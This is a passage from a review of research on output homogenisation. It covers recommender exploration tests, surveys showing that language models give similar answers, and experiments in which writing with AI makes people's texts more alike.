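Su and colleagues also tested the value of exploration data separately from the downsides of collecting it. They trained one model only on records from users who received exploration and another only on records from users who did not, then used both to serve recommendations without any exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploration data, and its advantage kept growing over three months.

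Researchers could also test whether a feedback loop concentrates demand by keeping each group's training records separate, so that the group's choices affect only its own recommender. Neither the podcast experiment nor the retail one allowed this test.

Ordinary tests, which split only the users, can still detect some benefits. Su and colleagues also tried ranking videos with a version of Thompson sampling. In an ordinary test with 0.3% of traffic in each group, the number of satisfied daily users rose over six weeks. People also responded positively to 1.25% more topics, a sign that their own viewing had broadened. The users who were shown the exploratory rankings benefited directly, perhaps because people on this service like new videos, so the gains did not depend on the shared catalogue. When Su and colleagues split the videos too, the number of videos with more than 100 or 1,000 reactions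 in a week rose by only 5% to 6%, much less than with reserved places.

Exploration can also become cheaper. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to the exploration system of a large short-video service at Google. The filter withholds a new video from a user if

$$p < \mu - 2\sigma$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the video will satisfy this user, $\mu$ is the estimated share of all viewers whom it satisfies and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose that a video has satisfied 3 of its first 10 viewers. If the system starts with no opinion about the video, the threshold is about 7%, so a user with a predicted chance of 15% still sees it. After 30 satisfied viewers out of 100, the threshold is about 21%, and the filter saves the video for a more promising audience. In a live test that split both users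 and videos, the service showed 20% fewer exploratory videos, yet the number of videos that it could recommend grew by 10%.

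## Surveys of what language models in use produce

Spotify, Netflix and the retailer could give different users different recommendations and compare the results. Outside researchers can't do this with commercial language models, so they send the same prompts to many released models and compare the answers. These surveys describe systems that people use, but the meaning of their results depends on the baseline they are compared with.

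### Artificial Hivemind

The survey *Artificial Hivemind*, from October 2025, started the current debate. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English queries from a public collection of conversations with GPT-4 to find out what people ask chatbots, and had another model pick out those that could have many good answers. That left 26,070 open-ended queries, of which 58% asked for creative content and 15% for ideas.

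More than 70 models each answered 100 of these queries 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and with the least likely tokens excluded. The paper reports 25 of the models in detail. The average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random across all queries. Min-p, a sampling method designed to make output more varied, helped only a little. At a temperature of 2, it still left 81% of pairs with a similarity above 0.7 and 61% above 0.8.

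Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. For each query, Jiang and colleagues also looked for the 50 most similar answers. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

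In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map. They described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

### The re-evaluation

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues tested these claims on new answers from 15 models and on the original answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. The two clusters did not hold up. A flat map leaves out most of the differences between embeddings, and on the new data it captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Three clustering methods that used the full embeddings found more than two clusters at nearly every setting. Labels that a language model assigned from the text alone also contradicted the description:

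| Time is compared to | New answers, 15 models | Original answers, 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers contain several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The weaver is one of many minor images, but the river dominates even more than the original description suggested, since two original answers picked at random would both mention it about 81% of the time. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced the least variety within each model.

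Their second objection is that a similarity above the 0.8 threshold is weak evidence that two answers share an idea. The baseline for comparison is randomly paired answers to different queries. These share no topic, so almost any two sensible answers to the same query will look similar beside them. A stricter baseline is pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, depending on how the ideas are separated.

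Still, the original pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often. If every same-idea pair passes and 32% of different-idea pairs do, at least 43% of all pairs would have to share an idea to reach the 61% that Jiang and colleagues measured with min-p. If only 20% of different-idea pairs pass, the minimum is just over half. These are rough estimates, because the figures come from different sampling settings and only partly the same models and queries, but they leave a lot of repetition that a shared topic can't explain.

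The count of eight models is harder to interpret. If the answers did not depend on which model wrote them, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is between 22 and the minimum of one, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human authors.

Jiang and colleagues had also concluded from min-p's failure that the lack of diversity must be fixed in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method says little about others, especially since human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity. They then tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt. The most effective, which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary) from 17 to 29 within a model and from 44 to 120 for all models together.

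The gain in variety of ideas was less certain. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify, but the share it could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Nobody rated the quality of the new metaphors. Prompting clearly raises measured variety, as does verbalized sampling, so the argument Jiang and colleagues made for a remedy in training does not hold in its current form, though training may still be the better place to fix the problem.

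The criticism does not refute the finding that models repeat themselves. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, which include newer models, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the original result. It is still unclear whether people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so models may use it more often than people do, or just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline.

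Jiang and colleagues concede that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation, but they count the division between river and weaver among the clear patterns in their data.

### Stories by models and by people

People were posting short stories online long before chatbots could write them, so models can be compared with human stories that are unlikely to contain chatbot text. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, used 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs write stories on a suggested theme. They kept human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes, and paired stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither author was likely to have copied the other. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt.

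Annotators read a reference story and two others, then chose which of the two had a narrative closer to the reference. Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed 86% of the time. When a model wrote the reference, they chose a different model's story over a person's 91% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, they still chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, though this figure comes from only 11 sets.

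Thennal D K and Hatzel applied an automatic method to 53,240 sets. The method compared themes, actions and outcomes, and it agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. When one candidate came from the same source as the reference, the method chose that candidate 31% of the time if the source was human and 74% to 90% of the time for most of the models. Choosing at random would give 50%.

A person's story is usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This can happen if the models' stories are close to the average of the human ones. If human stories were points scattered around a circle with a radius of 1, and the models' stories were a tight group at its center, every human story would be 1 away from the models' stories, but two human stories would be 1.27 apart on average. Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise suggest that the largest models converge on an average story. Smaller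 models' stories were also similar to each other, but differed more from human ones.

Forum readers may vote for unusual stories, which would make the human baseline more varied than ordinary amateur writing. Comparing two stories by one model with stories by two people is also a little unfair, since a single human author repeats themes too. Comparing stories by different models avoids this second problem and produces the same result.

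Thennal D K and Hatzel also showed each model all the stories the models had written so far and asked for one as different as possible. This made each model's stories less alike, but the models' stories were still closer to each other than to people's. This result is compatible with the gains from rewording metaphor prompts, because a test of which of two stories is closer can't detect that all the models' stories have spread out if the human ones are still further away.

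In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled each other far more than people's answers did, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured.

### Claims in chatbot answers and on web pages

For factual questions, the natural alternative to a chatbot is a web search. A group based mainly in Copenhagen, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the two on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to the Berlin Wall. They tested 27 models from four families in several steps:

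1. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about every topic, such as a request for an essay.
2. Another model split the answers into single claims, about 70 million in total.
3. Software grouped claims that implied each other, so that paraphrases counted as one.
4. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims for each topic.

A sample of fixed size misses more claims from a varied source than from a repetitive one, because a varied source has many rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated what share of each source's full range the sample had captured, and cut down the larger samples until that share was the same for all the models. They did the same with the top 40 Google results for each topic where that sample was large enough. Where it was too small, they left it unchanged, which puts search at a disadvantage.

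Search results still contained more varied claims than any model's output, with an average of 3,110 effective claims compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Models typically produced 940 effective claims without web pages to draw on, and providing pages added about 650. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, which matches what Springer and colleagues found for stories.

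The effective number of claims does not depend on whether the claims are true. Mistakes would therefore add variety to the answers of a small model that invents dates, or to an unreliable web page, just as wrong answers to mathematics problems do for a base model. The comparison is also between 40 pages by many authors and 200 answers by one system. Few users read either in full, so the gap describes what a population of users could come across more than what any one user learns.

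When asked in English about topics tied to particular countries, models reproduced more of the English Wikipedia than of the local-language one for five of eight countries, and the reverse was true for none. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, also found that leading models often reduce a large range of valid answers to a small standard set.

### Form against meaning

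Two answers can make the same point in very different ways. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 measures to separate similarity of meaning from similarity of form. Eight people first rated 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches answers sentence by sentence. The correlation between embedding similarity and rated similarity of form was 0.14, which could not be distinguished from chance.

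They then collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. For each measure they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model ($D_{intra}$), from different models ($D_{inter}$), and between random answers to any prompts ($D_{random}$). These combine into a score for how alike the models are:

$$N = \frac{D_{random} - D_{inter}}{D_{random} - D_{intra}}$$

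The score is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random answers do.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random answers | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
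| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues summarise the pattern as models saying similar things in different words. For example, one model might habitually end its answers with an offer of further help, while another does not. A reader of many answers could learn to tell the models apart by these habits and still get much the same advice from all of them.

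However, the score of 0.905 depends heavily on the random baseline, which has the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Random answers mostly concern different topics and so are far apart in meaning. If the baseline distance were 0.3, closer to what one might expect for different ideas on one topic, the same two distances would give a score of 0.62. Qiu and colleagues advise using $N$ only to rank the measures, but the ranking has the same problem, because a change of topic affects meaning far more than it affects the use of headers.

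### Answers in JSON

Software that uses a language model usually asks for the answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data so a program can find it. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested whether this request changes the answer. He gave 44 models 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", four times each. One version of the prompts asked for a single word, and the other asked for the same kind of word inside a short piece of JSON.

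When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% in JSON. The number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all prompts, Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were, given the answers of the other 43. An answer that the others give half the time counts as 1 bit, and one that they give a quarter of the time as 2 bits. The average fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON. Only six models individually changed enough to rule out chance, and all six moved towards the common answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the most unusual models in plain text, dropped from 2.63 bits to 1.32.

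Individual models' answers were only slightly more repetitive in JSON than in plain text, with the number of different answers per sample falling from 0.42 to 0.39. JSON mainly made different models' answers more alike. In ecologists' terms, it reduced beta diversity (differences between models) more than alpha diversity (variety within each model). It could also replace one habitual answer with another. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in plain text, but named it every time in JSON.

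Parikh tried other formats to find out why. XML, which models also often write for other software, had about the same effect as JSON. YAML and CSV, which models write less often, had no clear effect across all the prompts, and putting the answer in square brackets made the models slightly less alike. Forcing the output to be valid JSON added almost nothing to the effect of asking for it. Parikh therefore suspects that the training that teaches models to use software tools is the cause. The evidence is not clear-cut, because YAML and CSV did concentrate the answers to "Pick a word", and he tested only one wording for each format.

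This could matter when a company uses a model to simulate survey answers or choose products, because tests in a chat window would overstate how much models differ. It doesn't matter when a program extracts a date from an invoice.

### Cause and change over time

Jiang and colleagues don't establish why different models resemble each other. The models may have learned from the same web pages, from each other's output or from similar human preferences. A survey can't separate these causes, because finished models differ in all these respects at once and most companies publish little about their training. Parikh isolated one factor by changing a single instruction and keeping the models and questions the same. He found that asking for JSON changes the answers, but his study doesn't show how the models acquired that tendency.

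Qiu and colleagues compared checkpoints from two openly released lines of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching training stages. The embedding distance between the two lines was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after direct preference optimisation and 0.164 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Changes in form were mixed, with openings and closings becoming more distinct. Preference optimisation thus seems to have brought these two lines closer in meaning. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both, so they may share more tuning data than the models of rival companies do.

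Jiang and colleagues also tested reward models, which are used in preference optimisation. They had 25 people judge each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers, and compared the judgements with the models' scores. Agreement between people and reward models fell sharply among answers that people liked about equally. If reward models give such answers different scores, training with a weak KL penalty will favour one and nearly eliminate the others. The fall in agreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because when answers are about equally good, the remaining differences in human ratings are mostly noise, and even an excellent reward model would correlate poorly with them.

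Qiu and colleagues compared one model per year from each of five families between 2024 and 2026, using the same prompts and settings. Distances between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 of 25 measures and shrank on 17 of those. Distances between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those. Newer models thus vary less in their own answers but differ more from each other in most respects. The results for meaning were mixed, as the distance between models fell by 10% on whole-answer embeddings but rose by 9.6% on sentence-by-sentence matching.

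The first half of this can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that the variety of claims rose from release to release in every family except Qwen. They counted claims over 200 different requests, whereas Qiu and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same prompt. If an older model always makes the same 50 claims about the Berlin Wall and a newer one always makes the same 100, the effective number of claims has doubled, although both models repeat themselves completely.

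Neither trend isolates the effect of time. Newer models in the same family often differ in size and design, and five families are a small sample of the models people use. Commercial models are even harder to track because companies withdraw them. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to repeat their time-metaphor test with a slightly different prompt, but by then two of their fifteen models were no longer available.

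## Studies of people who write with language models

Surveys of released models measure what the models write on their own. People who write with a model can edit, combine or reject its suggestions, so their texts could be more varied than the model's answers. Much of this writing ends up online, where developers collect training data. If people who use the same models start to write alike, the next models will train on less varied text and may give their users less varied suggestions. This feedback loop would resemble the one in recommender systems and could contribute to model collapse.

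### Stories that start from a model's ideas

An early experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, randomly divided 293 people into three groups. Everyone wrote an eight-sentence story. One group had no help, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and the third could ask for up to five ideas. Then 600 other people rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness, which here meant how well a story suited its audience and could become a published book. Compared with the group that had no help, the results were:

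| | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Quality improved mainly for less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser identified with a short word test. Access to five ideas from a language model raised these writers' novelty ratings by 10.7%, while the most creative writers gained little.

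The similarity score compares each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The scores of unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, and Doshi and Hauser describe the rise of 0.87 points as 10.7% of that range, which doesn't mean that the stories became 10.7% more alike. The stories also moved about four points closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed near the idea they received.

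The diversity of people's stories seems to depend more on which ideas they receive than on whether they get help. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* extends the experiment with 300 plots that a model wrote as ten different personas. People who received these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people who worked alone. However, the researchers had designed the personas and checked that the plots were diverse, which ordinary users would have to do themselves.

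### The average effect across experiments

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who did not. The studies supplied 61 effect sizes, often several from the same experiment, so the analysis used a three-level model that separates variation within studies from variation between them. AI use made people's work more alike, and the result did not seem to be due to publication bias.

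The conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) reports that AI assistance raises the similarity of works by an average of d = 0.334, a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, a random AI-assisted work scores higher than a random unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. A reader could easily miss a difference of this size in a few texts.

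The effect varied with the task. De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the tasks into four types, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip, and did not differ clearly between these exercises, writing and visual art. People may rely more on a model's first suggestions when the problem limits what counts as a good answer.

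Two further results matter for the feedback loop, though only a few studies support each. Essays and artworks from after AI tools became common were slightly less varied than earlier ones. People who had worked with AI also produced more similar work on later tasks without it. If this second result holds up, removing AI-written text from training data would not fully restore variety, because people's unaided writing would also have become less varied.

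### Published writing before and after ChatGPT

The largest study of published text is by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts. For about 778,000 of them, the researchers gave each text a score for writing complexity and calculated how much the scores varied each month. They then looked for changes after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022:

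| Source | Texts | Sudden change at the release | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories on Reddit | 318,490 | None clear | Variance fell |
| Local news on Patch | 379,583 | Variance dropped | Variance fell slightly |
| Abstracts of computer science papers | 80,238 | None clear | An existing fall became almost three times as steep |

Timing alone can't show that AI caused these changes, since the people who post stories or papers also change over the years. Sourati and colleagues therefore used detection software to estimate the share of AI-written text, and tested whether this share helped predict later variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for news, the only source with a sudden drop. The Reddit result is fragile, because each prediction used the previous 20 months of data, which left only 63 months to predict. Only two years of the data came after ChatGPT's release.

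In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. Applicants' words became more varied, but their ideas became more alike, both within an essay and between essays. In three controlled experiments, AI use caused the same changes. Olmo 3's stories changed similarly during post-training, with their wording becoming more varied while their meanings converged.

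### What happens when a model rewrites a text

Sourati and colleagues also tested the effect of AI directly. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them. Because the originals are the baseline, nothing except the rewriting can explain a difference. The study reports that rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Results for two of the instructions, calculated from the study's rounded variances, were:

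| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro | Fix syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Fix syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Fix syntax and grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance usually fell, but how much it fell depended on the model and the instruction, and in one case it rose. The 16% fall could be due to chance.

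Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps the core content, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their originals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because texts written independently can also have high similarity. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used an OpenAI embedding, stories written without AI help had an average similarity of 0.83 with GPT-4 ideas that their writers had never seen.

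Embeddings can also miss a change in the argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three newer models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. The students' own revisions were smaller and went in many directions, while the models' moved the essays in a common direction.

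Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among heavy users. But users chose how much to rely on the model, so people without strong views may have relied on it more.

Tests in which a language model rewrites text probably overstate how much published text has changed so far. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examined how strongly abstracts reflect their authors' native languages. These traces weakened more when a model rewrote the abstracts than they did between abstracts from before language models and abstracts from after. The paper treats its rewriting result as an upper limit, because many authors don't use a model and others use one for only part of a text.

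Early trends in the total variance of text complexity can be a poor guide to the effect of wider model use. Suppose that rewriting with a model reduces variance by 30% and that a fifth of authors use it. If the rewritten texts have the same average complexity as the others, total variance falls by only 6%. If their average is one standard deviation higher, total variance rises by 10%, because the difference between the two groups' averages adds to it. In both cases, total variance is 30% below its original level once every author uses the model.

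### Quality, prompting and deliberate difference

One argument against concern is that AI raises average quality, and the evidence supports this for short stories by less creative writers. Raters also judged the college essays written after ChatGPT's release to be more creative, even when they considered many essays together, which Moon and colleagues attribute to more varied wording. Ratings can rise even as variety falls. Higher ratings give each writer a reason to keep using the model, while the loss of variety affects readers as a group.

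Another argument is that people can ask for something different and edit what they get. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested this in two randomised experiments, one in which 200 people wrote short stories and another in which 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini freely. The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus for originality and the other half one for technical quality.

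Most people with access to the model asked it for a complete draft, but few kept it unchanged. On embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the final texts. After editing, the texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. In the stories, this difference almost disappeared for wording but remained for meaning and style.

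The bonus for originality made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied than unaided pitches. It had no clear effect on the stories, where the groups were half the size. People with this bonus also copied less, with 67% of the three-word sequences in a typical pitch coming from the model, compared with 87% under the bonus for quality.

Editing seemed to help more than extra prompting. Story writers who were paid for originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, without a matching gain in variety. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more of its text, so practice alone may not solve the problem. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests showing users what a model tends to propose in similar situations, so they can avoid it.

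A third argument is that some writers now avoid phrasing that sounds machine-made. This is plausible, and Nature's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression* mentions researchers who have identified writers with persistently distinctive styles. But a distinctive style may not come from avoiding AI phrasing, and none of these studies measures how commonly writers avoid it or whether doing so makes writing as a whole more varied. Jo and Raghavan's experiments come closest, because people who wanted to stand out copied less.

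Vocabulary trends so far do not show that writers are avoiding words typical of AI more than they are adopting them. *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026) reports a study by Juzek that tracked 20 such words in news articles. Their frequency rose in 26 of 34 languages, with an average increase of 15.1%. Even if writers did avoid these words, their ideas could remain similar, as they did in the college essays.

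### From users' text to the next model

The evidence is much stronger for the first half of the loop than for the second:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| A model gives different users similar suggestions | Observed in surveys of models and in the first drafts that users received |
| The suggestions make users' texts more alike | Observed in randomised experiments |
| Published writing becomes more uniform | Observed on some measures; the role of AI is partly inferred |
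| This writing enters the next model's training data | Likely, because developers collect web text, but the amount is unknown |
| The next model's output becomes narrower as a result | Inferred from laboratory loops that mostly leave out human writers |
| That model narrows its users' writing further | Inferred |

Sourati and colleagues expect the loop to intensify the trend but did not train a model on the texts they collected. Their co-author Morteza Dehghani describes the same cycle in an article by USC Dornsife, also as a warning rather than a measured result.

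The laboratory loops only partly show what happens in the later links, because a person who edits a draft adds new information, much as fresh human text does. But an edited pitch that is two-thirds copied adds less of it than one written from scratch.

Comparing successive models can't settle the question either, because changes in post-training could also explain why Qiu and colleagues found newer models more repetitive.

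A direct test would train one model on texts that people wrote alone and another on texts that similar people wrote with AI, keeping the topics and the amount of text the same. New users would then write with each model, and researchers would compare how varied their texts were. Jo and Raghavan have published the texts and edit records from their experiments, which could be used for a small version of this test, but 600 short texts are far too few to imitate the training of a commercial model.
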